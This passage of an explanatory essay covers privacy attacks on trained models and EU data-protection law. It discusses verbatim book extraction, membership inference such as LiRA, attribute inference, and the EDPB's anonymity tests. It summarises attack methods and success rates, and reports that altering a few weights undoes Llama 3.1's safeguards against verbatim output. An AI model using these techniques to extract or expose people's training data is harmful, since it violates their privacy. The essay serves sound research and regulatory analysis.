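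The score can understate how much a model reveals about a person. It averages over all the tokens in a document, so one memorised date in a long letter barely changes it. It also measures the effect of leaving out only one document at a time. If 40 web pages give Bob's address, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page scores close to zero. Removing all 40 would show that the model can give the address only because people wrote about Bob.

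### Reproduction of training text

To make a model reproduce training text, an attacker needs access to the model and perhaps the opening words of the text. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of verbatim passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, including names and contact details (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Disclosure*). *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) reports estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data verbatim.

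Such averages can be very misleading about any particular text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is normally tiny, since even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

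Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. About 91% of the first Harry Potter novel was in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, the model could produce a near-perfect copy of the whole book. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, similarly rebuilt *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens. They also confirmed that changing a tiny fraction of the weights can undo the safeguards against verbatim output in the chat version of Llama 3.1, so a hospital that publishes weights cannot rely on such safeguards.

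Commercial models that outsiders can only query have also reproduced long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) counts a passage as extracted only if the match is so long and close that memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation.

To check whether a model could produce these passages by chance, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training. In one of these books, no passage reached a probability of a ten-trillionth of one percent, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a model trained without whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays. It reproduced text in only four small areas, all famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

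If a model reproduces a long passage, that is therefore strong evidence that the text was in its training data, but it doesn't show that any one copy was necessary. Phi 4 could quote Obama without having been trained on the book of essays. But if a passage about Bob exists only in the hospital's files, reproducing it is an individual-level inference.

Most personal details are much shorter than 50 tokens, and for them the output alone is weaker evidence that the detail came from the training data. A model that outputs that Bob has diabetes may only be naming a common disease, though a correct ten-digit telephone number is very unlikely to appear by chance. For many details in between, such as a birth year or an employer, one would have to compare the model with others trained without Bob's data to tell whether the detail came from that data.

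The book experiments show that a model with a very low average rate of memorization can still contain particular items in full, and this applies to the hospital's model too. They cannot be used to estimate how many patients that model exposes, because a bestseller exists in many more copies than a discharge letter.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, usually a complete one, and learns only whether it was in the training data. If the test is sound, this is an individual-level inference, because knowledge about people in general can't determine the answer. The answer may be trivial, as when the record is a public web page, or serious, as when all the training records come from an HIV clinic.

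Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, inferred whether a record was in a model's training data from how the model responded to it. Models tend to behave differently on examples they were trained on, for instance by being more confident. To learn what the difference looks like, the researchers trained imitations of the target model on data they had chosen themselves. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's. On hospital discharge records from Texas, its accuracy was over 70%.

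Accuracy can exaggerate what an attacker learns. According to Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, the attack on the Texas data flagged 86% of the records that had been in the training data (the true positive rate, TPR) but also about 39% of those that had not (the false positive rate, FPR). The share of flags that are correct, called precision, depends on the share π of members among the candidates:

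$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

If half the candidates are members, 69% of the flags are correct, but this falls to about 20% if only 10% of the candidates are members.

An attack that exposes a few people completely can also look harmless if judged by its accuracy. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 members and 10,000 outsiders, identifies 100 of the members with certainty, and guesses at random for everyone else. The expected accuracy is only 50.25%, even though the attacker knows that those 100 people were in the training data. Researchers therefore now report how many members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few outsiders, such as one in 1,000.

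The standard attack by this measure is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. The attacker trains many comparison models, some with a given record and some without, and judges which group the target model resembles on that record. In the published results listed by Jebreel and colleagues, LiRA found 33.2% of the members in the Texas hospital data at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It found 11.2% in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, at a rate of 0.001%. If 10% of the candidates are members, LiRA's precision on the Texas data would be about 97%.

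A common measure of an attack is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random outsider. Guessing scores 0.5. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) shows that this average can also mislead. On one set of image classifiers, a crude attack had an AUC of 0.60 and a low-compute version of LiRA had 0.56. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the crude attack found 0.1% of members, the same as guessing, while the low-compute LiRA found 3.3%.

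LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on language models because it requires training many comparison models. Many researchers used weaker attacks instead, and some tested them by comparing text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it. An attack can do well on such a test by recognising newer text, even if it can't tell whether a particular document was in the training data.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on up to 50 million web documents each. For models trained on their data in a single pass, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Further passes made the attack more successful. Two passes through half the data raised the AUC for one model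 from 0.620 to 0.744, and for another it rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

Of the 1,000 texts that the LiRA attack ranked as most likely to be training data for a model with 140 million weights, 713 were and 287 were not. If the ranking covered all of the roughly 7 million training texts and an equal number of others, the true positive rate was about 0.01% at a false positive rate of about 0.004%, so the top 1,000 included very few of the training texts.

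Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract the 713 texts and found that none was realistically recoverable. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can therefore reveal that a text was in its training data even if it would almost never reproduce the text, so a hospital that fails to extract any letters from its model hasn't ruled out inferences about individuals.

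Testing one document at a time may also understate a person's exposure. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference does work on large language models if the attacker tests many documents together, because weak signals from separate paragraphs add up. For a blogger with hundreds of posts or a patient with a long medical record, it therefore makes sense to assess privacy across all of that person's data.

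### Estimating a person's attributes

An attacker who has part of a person's record, such as age, job and postcode, can use a model to estimate a missing part, such as income or a diagnosis. The estimate is a guess, and it may not depend on that person's data having been in the training set, as with William and the warfarin model.

Researchers can isolate the individual-level part by running the same estimation on similar people outside the training data, as Cormode did with survey records. If the guesses were right for 85% of members and 84% of outsiders, only about one percentage point could come from the members' own records. This average can also hide outliers, because the one-point difference might come entirely from a few people whose diagnoses the model has memorised.

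*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) describes the most obvious way to learn about an individual from a trained model as a series of membership tests. The attacker tests whether the training data included a record with the target's known details and "AIDS", then tries "cancer", and so on. This is feasible only if there are few possible values, and each test takes effort and can be wrong. Finding a text with 64 or more bits of unpredictable content this way would be as hard as guessing an encryption key.

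Domingo-Ferrer is less worried about property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the training set as a whole, such as whether it consists mainly of pictures of white men. This usually reveals nothing about any one person. An exception is a system in which each phone trains on its owner's health readings, because a property of one phone's data is then a fact about its owner.

Attribute estimation is therefore the weakest evidence that a model has released information about someone in its training data. KC and colleagues likewise note that such estimation is hard to separate from a model's ability to generalise.

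### What raises and lowers memorisation

Models are more likely to reproduce text verbatim if it is repeated in their training data. Ma and colleagues found that extraction rates were higher for more popular books, which probably have more copies in the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which near-duplicates accounted for a large majority of memorised text, so removing duplicates before training should prevent much of the memorisation.

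Among some 38,000 news documents with at least one near-copy, counterfactual memorisation tended to fall as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). A model can easily reproduce a text that appears 100 times in its training data, but removing any one copy barely changes the model. Deduplication therefore does little to protect an unusual record that appears only once, such as a discharge letter about a rare disease.

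In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, unusual text such as tables, passages in capital letters and foreign languages scored highest. The hardest documents scored low because the models failed to learn them even when they were in the training data. People in small groups can be more exposed for a similar reason. Strobel and Shokri report that when developers forced a classifier to treat a disadvantaged group as well as it treated others, that group's membership risk rose. They suggest that the model had too few examples to learn a general pattern for the group and memorised its members' records instead.

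Larger models generally memorise more. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced much less text than Llama 3.1 70B. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, larger models were also more vulnerable to membership inference when the amount of training data stayed the same, but not when the data grew in proportion to the model. Longer texts, and texts that came late in training, tended to be easier to identify as training data. A smaller model can still sometimes reproduce more of a particular text. Pythia 12B could reproduce slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B could with a probability of at least 50%.

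### The case that realistic attacks are weak

Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and their colleagues at Rovira i Virgili University in Tarragona argue that these attacks pose less of a threat in practice than the literature suggests. Domingo-Ferrer first considers how much of the population the training data covers. Suppose Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a training set. She knows his age, job and postcode, and her attack flags a matching record. Unless the training set covers the whole population, the record may belong to someone else with the same details, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If it does, Alice didn't need an attack to know he was in it. She might still learn his income, but only if all the matching records show a similar figure.

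Jebreel and colleagues add four conditions for a serious threat:

- The model's accuracy on its training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data. A larger gap means that the model is overfitted, or too closely tailored to its training examples.
- Its accuracy on new data is within 5% of the best available.
- At least 95% of the attacker's flags are correct when 10% of the candidates are members.
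- The attack doesn't cost too much computation, such as training several extra models.

One study examined 13 attacks on classifiers in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 37 combinations came with enough information to check for overfitting. The model was not overfitted in 10 of these, and it was also competitive in only 7 of those 10. The attack was reliable enough in 16 of the 61 combinations. No attack met all four of the study's conditions.

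Jebreel and Sánchez then retested LiRA on models trained as a careful engineer would, with standard techniques against overfitting. Some models also started from weights pretrained on a large public image collection. The attacker could train 256 comparison models. The results for CIFAR-10, another collection of small images, were as follows.

| How the classifier was trained | Accuracy on new images | Members found at 0.1% FPR | Members found at 0.001% FPR |
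|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA study | 93.6% | 10.3% | 3.96% |
| With techniques against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.25% |
| The same, from already trained weights | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.07% |

Accuracy rose while exposure fell, so developers have good reason to train this way. These figures also overstate how well a real attacker would do, because a real attacker can't use the target's own training data to set the threshold for flagging a record. When the threshold was set without that data and 10% of the candidates were members, about 91% of flags were correct for the classifiers in the second row and 71% for those in the third. The records LiRA flagged also varied considerably from one training run to the next. On a traffic-sign classifier that started from pretrained weights, LiRA did barely better than guessing.

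This is good evidence that an accurate classifier, trained carefully on plenty of data, exposes few people to membership inference. Hayes and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for language models trained on a single pass through their data. Even so, at a precision of 71%, a flag raises the odds that someone was in the data from 1:9 to about 2.4:1, or roughly 22-fold. An employer or insurer may act on much less than certainty, and Jebreel and Sánchez do not claim that moderate precision removes the risk.

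Domingo-Ferrer's dilemma depends on which population the data covers. A complete register of a region's HIV patients covers that entire patient population, but the patients' identities are secret. An attacker who finds Neil in the register therefore reliably learns a sensitive fact about him. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals the disease when everyone in the data has it. Neil can also plausibly deny being in the data only if Alice knows just a few common details about him. If she has the text of his discharge letter, nobody else's record will match.

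The conditions for reproduction look much easier to meet. Llama 3.1 70B was a widely used model that wasn't built to be attacked, and an attacker can extract text from it without comparison models. Domingo-Ferrer objects that someone without the training data has no objective way to tell whether reconstructed data is real. Cooper and colleagues answer this objection for long passages whose text is available for comparison, using a probability threshold that they checked on books that could not have been in the training data. The threshold doesn't help an attacker who gets a plausible-looking address from a model and has nothing to check it against.

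The sharpest disagreement is about outliers. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues planted random sequences in training data and found that models memorised them early in training. Common remedies for overfitting did not prevent this. Only differentially private training did, and it reduced accuracy somewhat. Domingo-Ferrer replies that random sequences are likely to be outliers, which makes the test pessimistic. This is a fair objection for the average record, but a patient with a unique medical history is also an outlier, so the test is appropriate for assessing whether a model exposes any patient.

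A hospital would probably start from an existing language model and train it further on its own letters, which is known as fine-tuning. Domingo-Ferrer cites a 2024 study in which membership inference barely beat guessing on the original training data of language models, while fine-tuned models were far more vulnerable. Jebreel and Sánchez found that starting from already trained weights made classifiers less vulnerable than training them from scratch. These findings are compatible because they make different comparisons. Patients whose letters the hospital uses for fine-tuning are probably more exposed than people who wrote the web pages in the original training data, but less exposed than they would be if the hospital trained a model on their letters alone.

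## How European regulators test whether a model is anonymous

Regulators have to decide whether the GDPR applies to a model, even when an attack on it barely beats guessing. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which responds to a question from the Irish data-protection authority, states that a model trained on personal data does not always fall outside the definition of personal data, and that national regulators have to decide case by case.

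### Extraction and queries under Opinion 28/2024

A model built to supply personal data cannot be anonymous. Examples are a model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to imitate that voice and a model designed to answer questions about named people in its training data. Most of the opinion's analysis concerns models without such a purpose, like the hospital's. The EDPB considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in their weights. The weights don't have to look like records, because information can relate to a person even if only software can read it.

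Such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone will extract personal data directly from it, with little or no use of a query interface, is insignificant. The likelihood that anyone will obtain such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant. Both conditions must hold for every person whose data trained the model, given all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The hospital might meet the condition on queries with a filter that removes patients' names from the answers, but the filter would not stop someone with a copy of the weights from extracting data directly.

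The hospital has to supply the evidence that its model is anonymous. Regulators should look at which data it left out of training, how it filtered or pseudonymised the rest, what it did to prevent overfitting and, "crucially", whether it used techniques such as differential privacy. They should also ask for the ratio of training data to weights, and for reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. No single item is decisive. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may find that the hospital has breached its duty of accountability, even if nobody has extracted a patient's data.

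The opinion lists attacks that testing could cover:

- membership inference and attribute inference
- exfiltration, which means getting data out of the model
- regurgitation, in which a model's output repeats its training data
- model inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to the data behind it, such as a face
- reconstruction of training records

The EDPB warns that passing such tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks." A model that withstood every attack known in 2024 may still be vulnerable to one published in 2026, however good the 2024 tests were.

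Whether a model is anonymous affects the consequences of training it unlawfully. Suppose the hospital had no legal basis for training on its patients' letters. If the model retains personal data, that breach may make later use of the model unlawful too, and another hospital that adopts the model should check how the first one built it. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect its operation. Developers with a doubtful legal basis therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous.

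The opinion doesn't explain how to tell whether an output about Bob comes from Bob's record or from what the model has learned about people like him. It refers regulators to the 2014 guidance then in force for the criteria of anonymity, but that guidance was little help on this point.

### The 2014 definition of inference

*Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques*, from the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, names three risks: singling a person out, linking records about the same person, and inference. It defines inference as "the possibility to deduce, with significant probability, the value of an attribute" from other attributes. An effective technique had to stop all parties from "inferring any information" in the dataset.

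Cohen and colleagues object that the smoking study fails this test, as does nearly every statistical model, because such models are built to deduce one attribute from others. On the most literal reading, even the deduction that people over fifty are also over forty would count.

Cohen and colleagues also try a milder reading that tolerates small changes in belief, based on 1989 work by the statisticians George Duncan and Diane Lambert. Suppose Alice puts Bob's risk of cancer at 15% before the study, and the rule allows her estimate to change by a tenth of its value. After the study, her estimate must stay between 13.5% and 16.5%. Researchers could then publish only results that barely changed what their readers already believed. Neither reading depends on whether Bob took part in the study, so both conflict with the principle of inclusion-based protection. Cohen and colleagues do not think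 that the Working Party meant to ban useful statistics.

The Article 29 Working Party also held that if a controller kept the original records and handed over an extract with the names removed, the extract was still personal data for whoever received it. It took the same view of answers from a system with differential privacy, because the controller could still identify people in them. A hospital has to keep its patient files, so on this view even a count of its diabetes patients with noise added would have been personal data.

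### Three criteria in the 2026 draft

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 abandon both positions. The EDPB took comments until 30 October and had not published a final version by early December, so the details may change. The draft tests data against three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single individual.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a person's record with information about the same person elsewhere.
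- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data.

Data that passes all three is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the controller has to analyse it further.

No Inference matters most for models, because a file of weights has no rows to isolate or match. The draft treats a model as data aggregated into correlations between elements of the original information. An outsider can prompt the model with known facts about a person to elicit new ones. The draft also mentions attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous models, as an advanced way of recovering individual records from aggregates. Membership inference counts too. If someone works out that Alex's data was in a dataset made from a rowing club's records, they have learned that Alex belongs to the club.

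An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. To also be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data being tested, and be impossible to obtain from general knowledge or data about the population at large. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank finds from an anonymised set of old loans that people with certain attributes tend to default, and concludes that a new applicant is a bad risk. This inference is specific and may lead the bank to refuse the loan, but it is not meaningful in the draft's sense because the applicant was never in the dataset.

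The smoking study passes for the same reason, so the new definition meets the main objection that Cohen and colleagues raised against the old one. The new definition is more lenient than their own principle in one respect, because it does not count an inference against the data if the inference could never affect Bob's rights or interests, even if it depends entirely on his record. This exception probably covers few facts in a hospital file.

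### John Smith and the two datasets

Paragraph 71 of the draft gives three ways to establish whether an inference relies on the data under test. The best is to trace how the inference is drawn, which is often possible with statistics. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 between them. The sixth must therefore earn €70,000, and it is clear which figures that conclusion relies on.

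Nobody can trace an inference through billions of weights in this way. For opaque cases, the draft recommends the with-and-without comparison, and a footnote gives the reasoning in symbols. D is the original data and A is the anonymisation process, so A(D) is the release. D′ is D without any data relating to a man called John Smith. Someone tries to infer a property S of John Smith, such as a diagnosis, first from A(D) and then from A(D′). If the inference works in the same way from both, it comes from the population at large. If it works only from A(D), it relies on his records, and the release relates to him. For the hospital, A is the training process and A(D) is the file of weights.

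D′ leaves out everything that relates to John Smith, not just one document. This deals with the problem of Bob's address appearing on 40 web pages, but it makes the comparison hard to run. Some of the data about John Smith may be in other people's files, such as a letter about his sister that mentions his Huntington's disease. In a collection of web pages, that data could be almost anywhere.

Under a second footnote, the result is a matter of degree. The observer's prior belief can include whatever one could learn from A(D′), and the test is whether the actual release leads to a significantly different belief, "on which an action could turn". Suppose a model trained without John Smith's data gives a 12% chance that a man of his age and habits has had a heart attack. An insurer would hardly treat him differently if the hospital's model gave 13%, but it would if that model gave 95%. The draft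 doesn't specify how large a difference is significant and, as Brännvall and colleagues point out, it never mentions differential privacy, which would put a number on the limit.

The footnote's conclusion does not quite follow, because an inference that works from A(D′) could come from one other person's record rather than from the population at large. For example, John Smith's colleague may have caught the same infection on the same trip, and a model that reveals the colleague's diagnosis also reveals a good deal about John Smith's. In most such cases the release would fail anyway, because the colleague is entitled to the same protection.

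### When John Smith's data shaped the process

A bigger problem is the footnote's claim that an inference from A(D′) "cannot depend on John Smith's data" because D′ contains none of it. This follows only if A contains none of it either. By applying the same A to both datasets, the footnote relies on the independence assumption, which neither paragraph 71 nor its footnotes state.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants to publish how long its 1,000 patients stayed, in four classes, with every count rounded to the nearest ten. An analyst ends the top class at the longest stay, which is John Smith's 412 days. The next longest is 203 days. The top class contains 12 patients with Smith and 11 without him, so its published count is 10 either way. But a neighbour who knows that nobody stayed longer than Smith can infer his stay from the top class's upper limit.

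| Class limits set from | Counts computed from | Top class in the published table | Can the neighbour infer 412 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | D | 91–412 days | Yes |
| D | D′ | 91–412 days | Yes |
| D′ | D′ | 91–203 days | No |

Read literally, the footnote compares the top two rows. The published tables are identical, so the inference works equally well from both, and the hospital concludes that the inference comes from the population at large. But the neighbour could not learn from any statistic about the population that John Smith stayed for 412 days, because that figure comes from his file through the class limits.

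Let g be the analyst's rule, "end the top class at the longest stay", and write the limits as a subscript on A. The footnote's comparison is then between

$$A_{g(D)}(D) \quad \text{and} \quad A_{g(D)}(D')$$

whereas the comparison that detects the leak is between

$$A_{g(D)}(D) \quad \text{and} \quad A_{g(D')}(D')$$

The second comparison treats the analyst's rule as part of the process, which restores the independence assumption.

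The same mistake is easier to make with a model. Suppose the hospital first trains on all its letters to get good starting weights, then treats only a second round of training as A. For the comparison, it removes John Smith's letters from D and repeats the second round from the same starting weights. Both models might complete a sentence about him with his diagnosis, because the starting weights were trained on his letters. The model would then pass the comparison despite having memorised his diagnosis. Settings and filters chosen using his data can have the same effect, usually on a smaller scale.

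The draft can be read more generously. It describes the original dataset as the information that "was used to generate the given data", which could include whatever the analyst consulted when setting the limits. It also lets the person drawing an inference use information about the anonymisation process. On that reading, the hospital has to redo every step that depended on patients' data, and the neighbour's inference counts. But a hospital that repeats only the last step can reasonably say that it followed the footnote. The final guidelines could remove the ambiguity by adding that A includes every choice that anyone made using the data.

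### One exposed patient is enough

Both texts require protection for everyone in the data. Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every individual in it, although some may be better protected than others. If a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data and the holder does not treat the parts separately, the GDPR applies to all of it.

This test is harder for models to pass than for tables. A hospital can delete a risky row from a table and publish the rest, but it can't remove one patient's details from a model, because nobody knows which weights hold them. A single exposed patient therefore brings the whole model under the GDPR, even if the average rate of memorisation is low.

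An attack violates the No Inference criterion only if the attacker can tell whom it has exposed. The EDPB gives the example of someone who uses a dataset on a large organisation's staff to infer salaries. The method succeeds for only one employee, and the user can only guess which one, so it does not violate the criterion. An attack that identifies 100 of 10,000 patients with near certainty plainly does, if membership reveals something that matters, while an attack that is right 51% of the time about everyone probably doesn't. Flags that are correct in 71% of cases fall between these two. The draft requires enough confidence "in the circumstances at hand" to treat people differently, but gives no figure.

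### Whose abilities count after EDPS v SRB

Whether a person can be identified from data depends on who is trying to identify them. The leading case began with the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. The SRB passed pseudonymised data from this procedure to an outside party. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had failed in its duty to inform the people concerned.

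The Court ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls this a relative approach to data-protection law. When the SRB collected the data, it still had to tell people who would receive it, because at that point the data was personal from the SRB's perspective.

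The 2014 position on original records is hard to reconcile with this judgment. The draft builds on the judgment, so it can treat a patient extract as anonymous for a research institute even though the hospital keeps the files, but it sets two limits. First, if a cloud company runs the model on the hospital's behalf, the company is treated as having the hospital's ability to identify patients. Second, if a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data on, and one cannot rule out that the recipient has realistic means of identifying someone, the data is personal for that transfer and for the recipient, and indirectly for the holder too.

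### Published weights and query services

The rule on passing data on has serious consequences for anyone who publishes weights, because the people who might examine them on a public website include investigative journalists, unscrupulous companies, intelligence agencies and the patients' neighbours. The draft cites an earlier judgment in which the Court considered whether investigative journalists could identify someone from a press release, because the release was meant for the press. A hospital that publishes weights therefore has to consider the most capable people likely to take an interest. If one of them could realistically identify Bob, the weights are personal data for the hospital too, even if its own staff would not know how to extract anything.

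The draft includes a simplified approach for such cases, which ignores differences between holders and tests whether identification is possible at all. It may lead a hospital to treat anonymous data as personal, but it avoids the opposite mistake. Brännvall and colleagues consider it the natural choice for anything that anyone could obtain.

If the hospital keeps the weights on its own server, fewer people can access them. Under the draft, when security is appropriate, only authorised users count as reasonably likely to have access. Opinion 28/2024 lets regulators accept different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. The hospital can also limit how many prompts each user sends and what the answers contain.

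The server does not settle whether the model is anonymous, because the opinion also tells regulators to consider direct access to the model, regardless of the protections the hospital adds when it deploys it. In one of the draft's examples, a research institute with state-of-the-art security still assumes that its table may eventually leak through an error or an attack. Contracts that forbid users from identifying anyone can support technical measures but not replace them.

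The draft does not say what A(D) is when the hospital offers only a query service. Brännvall and colleagues ask whether the data under test is the weights or the answers. If it is the weights, the comparison has to allow for an attacker who can inspect the model and send it unlimited prompts. If it is the answers, the comparison covers only what users can obtain within the service's limits, so a model that would fail the test if its weights were released may still pass. The EDPS v SRB judgment points towards the answers, because they are all that the users receive. The hospital would still have to assess the weights from its own perspective and from that of anyone likely to obtain them in a leak. Lawyers also disagree about whether weights can be personal data.

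Limits on queries protect less than they appear to. An attacker can spread prompts over many accounts, and Brännvall and colleagues note that some attacks succeed even when a service returns only a label, such as "diabetic", without a probability. Users can also save the answers and apply a better attack later. The hospital can respond to a new attack by tightening the limits, retraining the model or shutting down the service, but none of this works for weights that people have already downloaded.

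The draft tells controllers to consider "reasonably foreseeable technological developments" but doesn't explain how to do so for a release they can't take back. Brännvall and colleagues suggest testing against a stronger attacker than the hospital expects. They add that this covers attackers with more information or computing power, but not necessarily better methods of attack. A mathematical guarantee would cover both.

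### When the original data is gone

Comparing A(D) with A(D′) requires the training data, D. If the hospital has deleted its training letters, it can't remove John Smith's and retrain. Paragraph 71 then offers a third option. The hospital may presume that an inference did not rely on the data under test if it demonstrates that someone could have drawn it from general knowledge or from information about the population at large.

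The hospital can cite national statistics to explain why the model outputs that John Smith, who is seventy-five, has high blood pressure, but statistics can't explain an output that gives a rare disease and the date of his admission. For cases in between, a similar model from another hospital that never treated him would be a useful benchmark. If that model assigns his diagnosis about the same probability, the presumption is well founded. This benchmark has an advantage over A(D′) because his data can't have entered it through earlier tuning. Its weakness is that the two hospitals may differ in their patients, equipment and the way their doctors write.

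The presumption is weaker evidence than the comparison because it shows only that somebody could have reached the conclusion another way. The model may still have memorised that John Smith has high blood pressure. The footnote on beliefs applies here too, so if national statistics put the chance that he does at 65% and the model raises it to 99%, the presumption should fail because general knowledge doesn't account for the difference.

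Deleting the original data has a drawback that the draft does not discuss. The EDPB counts prompt anonymisation and deletion of the originals in favour of a controller that relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, but deletion also removes the best way of showing that the anonymisation worked. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests its model, finds no significant leakage across the training records, and releases it. One person later withdraws consent and asks for erasure. If the company has deleted the training data by then, it can't repeat the comparison for that person, and the original test may have had little power to detect leakage about any one individual. An archived report would let a regulator review the old test but not rerun it. The hospital should therefore run the comparison before it deletes anything, and include the patients whose records are most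 unusual.

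## The dispute over whether model weights are themselves personal data

The EDPB's tests matter only if model weights can be personal data. In July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, a German regulator, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argued that a language model's weights never are. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), holds that the model stores no personal data, although its inputs and outputs may contain some. If that is right, the hospital needs no legal basis to post its weights online, however much information a stranger could extract from them.

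### Weights as pseudonymised records

*Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) presents the older, opposing view, which compares some models to pseudonymised data. Under the GDPR, this is data that nobody can attribute to a particular person without additional information kept elsewhere, such as a list that matches patient numbers to names, and it is still personal data. Let B be the training data, M(B) the model, and A another dataset that covers some of the same people. If someone who holds A can use M(B) to recover facts from B about those people, then A works like the list of names and M(B) like the numbered patient file.

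Different organisations can hold A and M(B). In *Breyer*, a 2016 case on IP addresses, the Court of Justice held that data can be personal even if another organisation has the information needed to identify someone. A clinic that also treats Bob knows his name, age and part of his medical history, so it may be able to recover the rest from the hospital's weights, even though the hospital never sent it a file.

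Veale and colleagues count an attack as "model inversion" only if it recovers facts about people in the training data more accurately than one could infer them about people outside it. This definition includes the with-and-without comparison, which makes one of their own examples, the warfarin model, look weak. The model reveals much of the same genetic information about William, who was not in its training data, as it does about the patients who were. They concede in a footnote that some critics see no privacy breach there.

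The Hamburg Commissioner objects to a similar comparison, between weights and encrypted text. Encryption pairs each plaintext with exactly one ciphertext, so the right key restores everything, but no key turns weights back into the training texts. Hacker (2026) makes the comparison in *AI in EU Law*, treating a prompt that brings out personal data as the key. On this view, weights are personal data if somebody is reasonably likely to use such a prompt, even by accident. Hacker thinks many current language models meet this test.

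Hamburg's point about encryption is correct, but it doesn't show that Bob's record is protected. A mechanism that discards 9,999 patient files and returns only Bob's is also irreversible, because nobody could rebuild the whole dataset from its output, yet it reveals his record in full.

Veale and colleagues have more serious doubts about their own proposal. People would gain rights over a model only if it had a security flaw, even though a model that resists every attack can profile them just as effectively. Someone who suspected a leak would often lack the dataset A needed to prove it. They call the approach "far from advisable as a foundation for future algorithmic governance." These are good reasons to want a different law for models, but they don't remove a leaky model from the scope of the current one.

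### Tokens and Mia Müller

The Hamburg Commissioner's main argument is that a language model stores word fragments and the relations between them, not whole names. A typical tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The piece "ogen" also occurs in "personenbezogen" ("personal", as in "personal data"). The model converts the tokens into numbers, and training adjusts further numbers, which the Commissioner calls embeddings, to capture how tokens relate to one another. As a result, "ller" may be more likely than "he" to follow "Mü", although "he" would also form a word, "Mühe" ("effort"). On this account, the relations reflect patterns in German, and the model doesn't contain Mia Müller's name anywhere.

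The Commissioner contrasts these fragments with IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which the Court of Justice has treated as personal data and which each point to or describe a person. In the Commissioner's view, tokens and embeddings lack "the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". If so, the means available to an attacker would not matter, because the stored information doesn't relate to anyone. The Danish regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

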